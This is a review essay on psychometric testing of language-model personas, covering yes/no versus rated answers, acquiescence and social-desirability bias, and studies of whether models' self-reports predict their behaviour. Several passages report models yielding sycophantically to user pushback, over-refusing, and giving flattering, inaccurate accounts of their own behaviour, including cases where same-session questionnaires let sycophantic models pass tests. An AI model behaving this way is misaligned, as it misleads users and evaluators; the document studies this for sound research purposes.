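A yes-or-no answer leaves out degree, conditions and reasons. A reserved woman who loves karaoke and a professional singer would both agree with "I enjoy singing in front of strangers", though the singer presumably means it more strongly. The reserved woman may enjoy it only in a dark bar with two friends beside her. Her equally reserved brother may disagree because he has a terrible voice, not because he is reserved. A conversation could bring out all of these differences.

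A classical result in statistics gives the price of losing degree. Take a normally distributed trait, sort people into "high" and "low" at the median, and correlate the label with some other variable. The correlation falls to

$$\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

of its original size, so 0.50 becomes 0.40. The trait then explains 16% of the variance in the other variable instead of 25%, and a researcher needs over half as many subjects again to make up for it. Splitting both variables at the median reduces 0.50 to 0.33. Uneven splits cost more. If nine in ten respondents land on the "yes" side, the correlation falls to less than 0.60 of its size, which matters here because models' default answers can be as lopsided as Llama-3-8B's on agreeableness.

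Adding up many answers recovers some of what a single answer loses. Someone who agrees with 28 of 30 statements about sociability is probably more sociable than someone who agrees with 18. But the sum only works as a scale if the statements differ in strength. "I like company" and "I can't bear an evening alone" separate mildly sociable people from extremely sociable ones, but thirty statements that any sociable person would accept do not. Filters that keep only clear-cut statements tend to leave the designer with statements that any sociable person would accept.

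Another way to recover the degree of agreement is to record the probability the model assigned to "yes". Companies often don't reveal these probabilities, and Tosato and colleagues could not get them for Claude. A high probability also doesn't necessarily mean the answer is stable. When Tosato and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning, the GPT-OSS and Qwen-3 models assigned higher probabilities to the words they produced, but their ratings varied more from run to run.

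A finer scale may not change the conclusions much. In a check for *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios. It picked one of three ways of handling its character's emotions in one version and rated all three from 1 to 5 in the other. Every significant correlation with the characters' personality traits kept its direction. In both versions, for example, conscientious characters were less inclined to express what they genuinely felt. But the check covered only one model, and a choice among three options carries more information than a yes or no.

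### A habit of agreeing

Some models say yes too readily, and the usual headline score cannot show it. These three hypothetical models all score 75% on a balanced test:

| Model | Correct on "agree" items | Correct on "disagree" items | Score if half are "agree" items | Score if 80% are "agree" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even performer | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agrees readily | 95% | 55% | 75% | 87% |
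| Disagrees readily | 55% | 95% | 75% | 63% |

The easy agreer accepts nearly half of what its persona ought to reject, which a user would notice quickly. Using equal numbers of "agree" and "disagree" items stops this habit from inflating the score but still hides it. Printing the two middle columns would reveal it. Rechecking the balance after removing refusals is also worthwhile, because a test that has lost most of its "disagree" items will inflate the easy agreer's score by 12 points.

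The habit of agreeing can also hide ability. In signal detection theory, the standard account of yes/no judgements, a respondent has graded evidence about each item and says yes whenever that evidence passes a threshold. On this account, the easy agreer distinguishes the two kinds of statement better than the even performer and loses points only because its threshold is too low. With a well-placed threshold, it would score about 81%.

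Meyer and colleagues used similar arithmetic to separate habit from trait in ordinary questionnaires. Some items measure a trait directly, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and others measure it in reverse, such as "I keep my cool". If $\bar{R}_f$ is a respondent's average answer to the direct items, $\bar{R}_r$ the average answer to the reversed ones, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale, then

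$$\text{trait} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r) \qquad \text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might average 4 on the direct items and 2 on the reversed ones, which gives a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A respondent who answers 4 to everything gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

People who agree that they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool. Across the Big Five, human correlations between items describing a trait and items describing its opposite ran from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the 56 models they ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that gave higher ratings to items about worrying usually also gave higher ratings to items about keeping their cool. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale whatever the item and others towards the low end, a pattern that a general eagerness to please would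 not produce.

More capable models showed less bias, but still enough to matter. Across the questionnaires and tasks that allowed the comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. Among the open ones, model size had no significant effect on the bias.

Meyer and colleagues examined 29 measures of personality and risk-taking, some with all items pointing the same way and some evenly balanced. On the one-directional measures, the models looked consistent, with values of Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of how closely related a set of items is, with a maximum of 1) between 0.85 and 0.96. On the balanced measures, alpha fell to about zero. Balancing had removed the response bias and left almost no other consistent pattern in the answers. Response bias also distorts behavioural tasks.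 If option B is always the risky lottery, a model that merely favours the letter B appears to seek risk. The researchers suggest reversing the response labels on half the items as an easier way to balance a test, but nobody has tried it.

The finding comes from tests of models in their default state, so it is a serious objection to using questionnaires to compare default characters. It is a weaker objection to persona benchmarks, because telling one copy of a model to be an anxious recluse and another to be a cheerful host creates real differences for the items to measure.

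Other researchers have found stable profiles even without personas. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* reports coherent and relatively stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptoms. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model is answering, although matching a model to itself was harder across languages than within one. This stability doesn't refute the bias account, because Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was also stable, at least within the same type of questionnaire. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) offers better evidence for real dispositions. Its 240 items, written for language models, yielded five factors that reappeared when the researchers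 split the data in half, although one factor, verbosity, weakened considerably without OpenAI's four models. Questionnaires written for humans may therefore be part of the problem.

### Order and wording

Tosato and colleagues gave 25 or 29 models (the paper reports both numbers) two standard questionnaires, one with 44 items on the Big Five and one with 27 on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the questions one at a time, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and repeated this with the questions in 250 random orders. They also made 100 paraphrases of each question. They measured instability as the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question. It exceeded 0.3 on the five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters.

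The researchers take this as a sign that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. The number alone supports a weaker conclusion, since a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages several items, so independent variations partly cancel out, and moving from 4 to 5 would not change a yes to a no. Binary answers are less stable when a model is near the dividing line between yes and no, because a small change there reverses the answer. A tester can find the statements where this happens by asking each one several times in different settings and checking which answers change.

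The order of the statements affected the answers only when earlier items stayed in the conversation, so testers can easily remove the effect by presenting each statement in a new conversation. However, few real uses of a chatbot resemble this. Keeping the history made the 19 smaller models much more erratic and the four models above 50 billion parameters steadier, so a tester who removes it may misjudge models in either group. Even then, a benchmark that puts example statements in the prompt still has to vary the order of those examples.

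Wording is harder to deal with. Among those four larger models, paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering alone, while the smaller ones showed no clear difference. The tester can put each statement in several wordings and average the results, which is practical when each answer is one word long. But a paraphrase can change the meaning of a statement. To make the questionnaires suit models better, Tosato and colleagues rewrote "Tends to find fault with others" as "Leans towards a critical tone". A very polite reviewer could truthfully agree with the original and disagree with the rewritten version. Some apparent instability may therefore be a correct response to a change of meaning, and averaging would hide it. The rewritten questionnaires were about as unstable as the originals.

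In this study, letting the model reason before answering usually made its answers vary more, apparently because it found different justifications on different runs, which led it to different conclusions. Reasoning also reduces the saving from binary answers, since the model may write several paragraphs to produce one word.

### Answers that look good

Balancing the items does not correct for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A model that always gives the flattering answer will accept "I am kind" and reject "I am cruel", just as a truly agreeable model would. The arithmetic above counts these answers as trait rather than bias.

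Training seems to be one reason models give desirable answers. In a study of 244 models, Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that the training shifted Big Five scores towards desirable traits. They also found only small differences between models. Badly chosen questions are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers first checked whether the items in five inventories suited what they were meant to measure. The original human items failed this check, and items adapted for language models passed. Small differences would be expected if most developers train their models towards the same pleasant answers.

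The standard remedy in human testing is to make respondents choose between equally flattering statements. Psychologists call this "forced choice", a confusing name here because it doesn't mean forcing a yes-or-no answer.

In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) had six models rank groups of three similarly desirable statements drawn from the 120 items of a Big Five inventory, and compared the results with ordinary seven-point ratings. They reported consistency scores of 0.78 to 0.93 for the rankings and 0.33 to 0.85 for the ratings, and concluded that the ranking test distinguished models better and depended less on temperature.

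The two consistency scores measure different things, though. The ranking score counts how often a model puts two statements in the same order when the group is reshuffled, and a model that ranked at random would average about 0.66. The rating score compares a model's average on direct items with its average on reversed ones, and a model that answered 4 to everything would score a perfect 1. GPT-4o's scores of 0.92 on rankings and 0.73 on ratings therefore cannot show that rankings are more reliable. The temperature experiments covered only the ranking test, so they don't compare the two formats. The low rating scores are still informative. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.33 means that its scores for the same trait on direct and reversed items were, on average, nearly five points apart on a seven-point scale.

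Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) ran a better experiment in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered as each persona, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. In both conditions, it rated 60 statements one by one and also compared the same statements in 30 pairs, indicating which statement was more accurate and by how much. The statements in each pair concerned different traits and were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

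The nine models were each scored on five traits, giving 45 scores that the instruction could shift. All 45 shifted significantly in the flattering direction when models gave ratings, but only four did when they chose between pairs. The pairs were usually somewhat worse at recovering the persona's intended profile, though for most models the correlation between measured and intended scores stayed at 0.5 or above. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The recovered profiles are good evidence that, once a model has a persona, its questionnaire answers reflect much more than a habit of agreeing.

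Telling a model to make a good impression is a stress test, and an ordinary benchmark may produce less bias towards flattering answers. Okada and colleagues therefore recommend ratings for recovering an assigned persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs for audits and comparisons where flattering answers could distort the result. Matched pairs also need more elaborate scoring. If a tester only counts how often the model picks each trait's statements, a point for one trait is a point lost for another, so no model can score high on every trait. The matching also depends on ratings of how desirable each statement is. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied these ratings, which the researchers checked against human norms but which may not hold in another culture.

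A persona benchmark could borrow the idea without the elaborate scoring. Each question would pair a statement that the persona accepts with an equally flattering one that it rejects, and the model would choose the one the persona would say. The answer would still be one word, and random guessing would still score 50%. A habit of agreeing could not affect the score, but a habit of picking the first option could, so the tester would have to put the right answer first in half the pairs.

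## Whether a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour

Even when a tester balances the items, varies the wording and pairs equally flattering statements, a model's answers can still be unrelated to its behaviour. Checking this requires collecting both and correlating them. Three studies from 2026 did this with better controls than earlier work. Their models had no assigned persona, except in one condition of one study. The researchers mostly asked for ratings or percentages rather than yes or no, so their results apply only partly to agree/disagree tests.

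The correlation between self-description and behaviour can also be measured either across models or across situations. If models that describe themselves as cautious do act more cautiously than others, a questionnaire could help someone choose between 25 models. The same questionnaire could still be useless to someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know in which situations it will be reckless.

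### Comparing models with one another

Earlier evidence of a gap between self-report and behaviour came from questionnaires written for people, and models might describe themselves accurately if asked about things that models do. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and giving in to a user who disagrees. There were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation.

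Contreras kept 100 of the statements, which fell into five groups: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them), deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and firm opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help). The scores were highly consistent between runs. In every group, scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15.

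To measure behaviour, Contreras used 20 casual requests that each invited one of these tendencies without demanding it. One asked how many litter boxes two cats need, which a wordy model could answer at length. Another asked for a thriller scene in which the hero gets a fake driving licence. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 behaviour samples. Three LLM judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each rated every sample except those from their own company's models, and 151 people rated 300 of the samples. The people and the LLM judges used the same five statements, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

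| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved. The models' descriptions of themselves had almost no correlation with people's ratings (mean 0.09, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

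Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Much of the correlation comes from GPT-5.4 Nano, which described itself as by far the least wordy model and was also rated least wordy by people. When Contreras compared the models within each of the 20 requests, the relation was smaller but more dependable, averaging 0.22. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how much a model wrote (0.12 with word count), but it predicted somewhat better how often the model offered further help (0.35).

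### Whether noise explains the gap

Human ratings are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation, so a weak correlation could be hiding a strong relation. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, $r_{xx}$ the reliability of the questionnaire score and $r_{yy}$ the reliability of the human ratings. For guardedness, the reliabilities are 0.975 and 0.62. The square root of their product is about 0.78, which is the highest correlation a tester could expect to observe even if self-description and behaviour matched perfectly. Dividing the observed −0.14 by 0.78 gives a corrected correlation of about −0.18.

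Correcting for noise in the ratings can enlarge a correlation, but it can't turn a negative one positive. If the true correlation for guardedness were 0.5, the expected observed value would be about 0.39, which is above the 95% interval for the actual observed value, which ends at 0.16. Noise therefore doesn't explain the gap for guardedness, which was also the trait people rated most reliably. Three of the other correlations also stay small after correction. Only the correlation for verbosity rises much, to 0.71, because the human ratings of verbosity have a reliability of just 0.31. A correction this large depends heavily on the accuracy of the reliability estimate.

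However, the formula doesn't show whether the 20 requests were the right ones. Only four of them aimed to bring out caution, and on those four the guardedness correlation was 0.35 instead of −0.14. A model may well be cautious only when a request calls for caution. But the 0.35 is based on only six to nine human ratings per model and is not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$). The correlation for responsiveness fell to −0.42 on its own four requests, and the mean over all five tendencies was 0.01. More requests of this kind would make a much better test, as would more models, since reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

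### When LLM judges agree with the questionnaire

On responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. A designer who couldn't afford human raters and checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have seen only the higher correlation and been reassured. The questionnaire and the judges might share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like that people don't apply in the same way.

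The statistics support this idea only weakly. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is significant at $p = 0.042$, but would not be after correcting for tests across the five tendencies. The judges also rated all 2,500 samples, while people rated only 300, so the judges' averages should be steadier, which by itself favours a higher correlation. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises 0.18 to 0.26, which narrows the difference a little.

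Contreras also tested whether a single shared factor could explain all three sets of scores. If it could, the correlation between self-report and people would have to be at least as large as the product of the other two correlations:

$$r_{\text{self, people}} \geq r_{\text{self, judges}} \times r_{\text{people, judges}}$$

The left-hand side is 0.18 and the right-hand side is about 0.32, so the inequality fails. But the 95% interval for the shortfall includes zero, and with 25 models the single-factor explanation remains possible. An earlier version of the analysis rejected that explanation. Contreras then found that some items had been scored in the wrong direction, and correcting them weakened the evidence against a single factor and removed a positive correlation for guardedness.

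The agreement between judges and self-report held up when Contreras controlled for response length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these surface features don't account for it. Designers can't rely on length controls, which many judging systems already use, to remove this agreement, and would do better to have people rate at least some of the samples.

### What a model knows about itself in particular

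A developer who has only one model, rather than several to compare, could ask it where it is likely to misbehave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well this works on nine existing evaluations of behaviour, including sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They used 12 model entries from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

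Each evaluation covers many situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, each situation is an exam subject, and the measured behaviour is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The researchers described each situation, asked the model how often it would show the behaviour, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. They did this separately for each model and evaluation, and the average correlation was 0.04. Some models predicted that they would never show the behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject, so its predictions can't be used to identify the subjects where it gives in most often.

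When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model the exact questions on which they had measured it, the correlation rose to 0.24. By itself, this looks like modest self-knowledge, but they also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked whether other models' answers about themselves predicted this model's behaviour.

| What the model sees | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
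|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself. With the exact questions, asking about agents in general did better by about 0.03. That difference is small enough to be chance, but a model with real knowledge of itself should have done clearly better when asked about itself.

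Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors, so the 0.35 in the last column is weaker evidence against self-reports than it appears. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. A model's answers seem to reflect a prediction of what an AI assistant would do, which is sometimes accurate because the model is itself an AI assistant.

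Perhaps there was little about any one model to know. If all models give in on the same subjects, general knowledge is as good as self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation was particular to a model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. On a test of which exam subjects a model finds hard, the share was only about 4%, so failure there means little. On the evaluations of whether an agent keeps to a company's policies, it reached about 97%. Self-reports did no better on those, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.08. Those two evaluations involve long interactions, which are harder to forecast from a description, so some of the failure may be a failure of forecasting.

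A model's answers may contain a little information specific to its own behaviour. After the researchers removed what the other models' behaviour could already predict, answers based on the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (interval 0.05 to 0.20). But this correlation could also arise if the model picked up on something in the questions that the other models' behaviour happened not to reflect.

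The word "you" did consistently make models' answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the test of exam subjects, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves. This resembles the flattering bias in personality questionnaires, and a tester can remove much of it by asking about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves a little less confidence than the rest.

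On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports predicted behaviour only 0.02 better than the small models' did (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible. Giving a model its own measured history raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but a different model that read the same history reached 0.28. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions about the behaviour in those records, but it also changed how they behaved, so the trained models partly described what they had been like before.

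### Questions about a specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, defended self-reports. Broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, so a Big Five questionnaire may fail for reasons that aren't specific to language models. Psychologists get better predictions from the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions guide what they do, and that those intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Questions based on the theory specify the behaviour, the setting and the time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

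A Big Five item might ask whether the model is cautious. A specific item would read "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds to 11 models and then set them four tasks:

- In a card game, the model chose how many cards to turn over, each of which could bring a reward or a penalty.
- To measure sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma, showed it a conflicting opinion and asked again.
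- The honesty task asked factual questions and recorded the model's confidence before and after it reviewed its answers.
- A word-association test looked for implicit bias, such as linking a group with a stereotype.

For each task, the specific questions came in two versions that described different policies, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. The researchers also varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 runs per model and task. They then measured whether stronger endorsement of a policy correlated with matching behaviour across runs of the same model, whereas Contreras compared different models.

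When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks, which is within the range found in humans. For the best Big Five traits, the figure was 0.06 to 0.07. Only three of 88 Big Five correlations were significant, fewer than chance would usually produce, and two of those three were opposite to the expected direction.

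Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the design favoured the specific questions. Those questions named the policy that the researchers then used to score the behaviour, while the Big Five items were used to predict how one model would vary across temperatures and random seeds, and nobody would expect a personality trait to track a random seed. Between models, those with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game. With only 11 models and several traits to choose from, this is at most weak evidence that Big Five scores predict behaviour.

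On implicit bias, the correlation was strongly negative, at −0.59. Models gave more stereotyped associations when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers had expected a mismatch because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They left this task out of the 0.40 figure, which falls to 0.25 when it is included.

### How a shared session creates agreement

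A deployed model usually hasn't just filled in a questionnaire, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. They also checked how well the answers matched across the two arrangements, and did the same for the behaviour.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same session | Answers and behaviour, separate sessions | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behaviour |
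|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link between the models' answers and their behaviour held for honesty but not for sycophancy. The last two columns help to explain why. On sycophancy, the models' answers were reasonably consistent, but their behaviour in one arrangement was unrelated to their behaviour in the other, because filling in the questionnaire had changed what they did next.

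When a language model is asked about itself and then tested in the same conversation, its answers and behaviour can agree even if it has no lasting tendency either way. The model produces each reply from everything already in the conversation, including its own earlier answers. Asking whether it intends to rely on its own judgement works as a mild instruction to do so, and if it says yes, it may act consistently with that answer. It may also endorse whatever policy the questions describe, so that its answers and behaviour both follow from the same text.

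Suppose a model normally gives in to a contrary opinion four times out of five. In one conversation, a tester asks whether it intends to judge independently, and it agrees strongly and then stands firm every time. In another, the tester asks whether it intends to defer when uncertain, and it agrees mildly and then gives in half the time. The correlation between the strength of the model's stated intention and how often its behaviour matches that intention is positive. If the tester instead measures behaviour in fresh conversations, the model gives in four times out of five regardless of what it said earlier. The correlation is then negative, because the model's behaviour matches its strong intention to be independent one time in five and its mild intention to defer four times in five.

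In tests of sycophancy, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 hardly ever gave in when the questionnaire was in the conversation, but gave in most of the time when it wasn't. A safety tester who asked about sycophancy and then measured it in the same conversation would have passed all three. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate sessions for any test meant to predict behaviour in use.

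They found a similar pattern when they compared pairs of runs that differed only in the policy described. On the card game, larger changes in the answers went with larger changes in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.46. On sycophancy, the correlation was −0.02, even in the same session. This comparison doesn't work for honesty because the two honesty policies (giving calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable) aren't opposites.

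That leaves the honesty result of 0.53 as the best case for self-reports. It depends heavily on Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations from 0.86 to 0.97, while seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. With all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across sessions. The models were also not asked about AI agents in general, so a model could use general information about how AI assistants handle confidence, endorse the policy that fits them, and be right about itself by accident. Adding the control that Blandfort and Pawar used would show whether these three models' answers reflect information specific to themselves.

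Their study also shows that asking specific questions is not enough to make a model's answers predict its behaviour. They asked about the exact behaviour they measured, in separate sessions, and still found a correlation of only 0.04. The two results are compatible if a few models can predict a few of their own behaviours, because an average over nine evaluations would largely hide this.

### Adding a persona

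Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the model personas, because changing the temperature or the random seed does not give it a particular character. They repeated the tests in both session arrangements using 30 character descriptions with a range of occupations, backgrounds and personalities. If the model's answers were not linked to its behaviour because it lacked a stable identity, a persona should have restored the link.

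The personas made the self-reports more consistent between sessions in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, with an average gain of 0.14 in the correlation. In half of them, the answers also varied more from one condition to another, as they should if the characters differ. But across separate sessions, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, which is still indistinguishable from zero, and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lacked a clear positive link gained one.

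A designer who checks a persona with a questionnaire could therefore see steady, distinctive answers and wrongly assume that the model also behaves in character. The four tasks are a narrow test of whether it does, because it isn't obvious how a retired nurse should play a card game or how confident she should be about a factual question. A persona might show more readily in conversation, where other studies have measured assigned personas.

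### What carries over to yes-or-no answers

Switching from ratings to yes-or-no answers is unlikely to make the self-reports better predictors of behaviour. Contreras's models already gave very steady ratings, so a simpler format would have little random error to remove, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how strongly a model agrees. If an even split between yes and no reduced the correlation by the usual fifth, the 0.40 for verbosity would fall to about 0.32.

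The exact figures may not transfer, because the format changes the answers. Contreras's 60 scenario items covered the same habits as the rated statements, but the two sets of model rankings were almost uncorrelated (mean correlation −0.07). A yes-or-no version could produce a third ranking, and these data don't show whether it would match the models' behaviour more closely.

Denial would probably be worse in a yes/no test. A model that predicts it will misbehave 0% of the time in every situation would answer "no" to every question, and one whose predictions range from 5% to 30% would probably do the same. The second model's percentages rank the situations by how likely it thinks it is to misbehave, and yes/no answers would lose that ranking.

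Asking a model to choose between two situations avoids this problem, because the model only has to say where it would misbehave more, not admit that it misbehaves often. The answer can still be one word. Blandfort and Pawar gave models descriptions of two situations and asked in which they would be more likely to show the behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.22 with actual behaviour, compared with 0.04 for direct estimates from the same kind of description. The advantage disappeared when the models saw the exact test questions, with correlations of 0.22 for comparisons and 0.24 for direct estimates. Comparisons therefore seem to help mainly when the tester can only describe the situations, which is also when the tester has most reason to ask the model instead of measuring its behaviour.

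## Whether a persona that changes the answers also changes the behaviour

A questionnaire can be a poor guide to a model's default character and still be useful for checking an assigned persona. When a tester instructs a model to be reserved, the tester knows what caused any change and which way the behaviour should move. If the model then disagrees with statements about enjoying parties and also becomes quieter in conversation, the questionnaire has worked. If only its answers change, a developer who relies on them could release a model that scores as reserved but is chatty in conversation.

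### What people noticed in 500 chatbots

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, built 500 chatbots and had 500 people each talk with one. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind today's best, so the exact figures are dated. Each prompt specified a high or low level of one Big Five trait and listed five adjectives, such as "extremely kind" and "extremely unselfish". It also gave the chatbot one of five jobs: interviewing the person, helping with a crisis in public service, offering emotional support, planning a trip or teaching a topic. There were ten chatbots for each combination of trait, level and job.

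The conversations averaged eight or nine turns. After each one, the person rated the chatbot on a 15-item Big Five questionnaire. The chatbots rated themselves on the same questionnaire and on two longer ones. The self-ratings cost $37.41, and the human study cost $1,091.57, or about $2.20 per conversation.

In the job interviews, chatbots with high extraversion rated their own extraversion at 4.86 out of 5, and those with low extraversion rated it at 1.32. People rated them 3.70 and 3.40. Only ten people rated each kind of chatbot, so the true difference in people's ratings could be from about −0.4 to 1.0, but even 1.0 is far less than the 3.54-point difference in self-ratings. People did notice the difference in agreeableness, rating the chatbots with high agreeableness 4.20 and those with low agreeableness 1.57.

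These are the differences between the high and low versions, averaged over the five jobs, with the correlations that Zou and colleagues report between self-ratings and people's ratings:

| Trait | Difference in self-ratings | Difference in people's ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.65 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 3.37 | 2.42 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.68 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
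| Neuroticism | 3.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 3.56 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The personas changed how the chatbots behaved. With all five jobs pooled, people gave significantly different ratings to the high and low versions of every trait. But for the four traits other than agreeableness, the difference in people's ratings was only about an eighth to a quarter as large as the difference in the self-ratings. The self-ratings also didn't predict which trait people would see most clearly. It was agreeableness, even though the self-ratings changed by a similar amount for all five traits and least for that one.

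Whether people noticed the assigned personality also depended on the chatbot's job. They could tell conscientious travel planners from careless ones (4.60 and 3.20) but not conscientious tutors from careless ones (4.20 and 4.17). Perhaps GPT-4o explains topics in an orderly way whatever adjectives are in its prompt, while a careless travel planner has more chances to forget something.

The extreme self-ratings are less impressive than they look, because Zou and colleagues put the personality description before every questionnaire item and told the chatbot to answer accordingly. A model that has just read that it is extremely energetic needs only reading comprehension to agree with a statement about having energy.

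### Separating the trait from the method

The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, is a standard way for psychologists to check whether scores reflect a trait or the method of measuring it. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and correlate every score with every other. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and scores for different traits should correlate more weakly (discriminant validity). If two different traits measured by one method correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods, the scores depend too much on the method.

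Zou and colleagues used this approach to compare the three questionnaires with people's ratings:

| Comparison | Valid scores should give | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, two questionnaires | High | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Same trait, questionnaires and people | High | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Different traits, same questionnaire | Low | 0.51 to 0.54 on average |
| Different traits, people's ratings | Low | 0.39 on average |

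The questionnaires do badly on this check. On the shortest one, chatbots' extraversion scores correlated at 0.65 with their openness scores, but at only 0.23 with people's ratings of their extraversion. People's ratings of different traits also correlated with each other, though less strongly.

The agreement between the three questionnaires in the first row is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, because the questionnaires are nearly the same method. In each one, the same model rates short statements after reading the same description.

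The correlations between the chatbots' self-ratings and people's ratings of them average about 0.32, close to the average of 0.36 for humans in a meta-analysis that Zou and colleagues cite. The chatbots' correlations should have been higher than those for humans, because extreme instructions create large differences that are easier to detect. However, each correlation seems to cover all 500 chatbots, including the 400 whose prompts didn't mention the trait. (The self-ratings would be much more spread out if the correlations covered only the other 100.) The differences between high and low versions are therefore a better measure of what the steering did.

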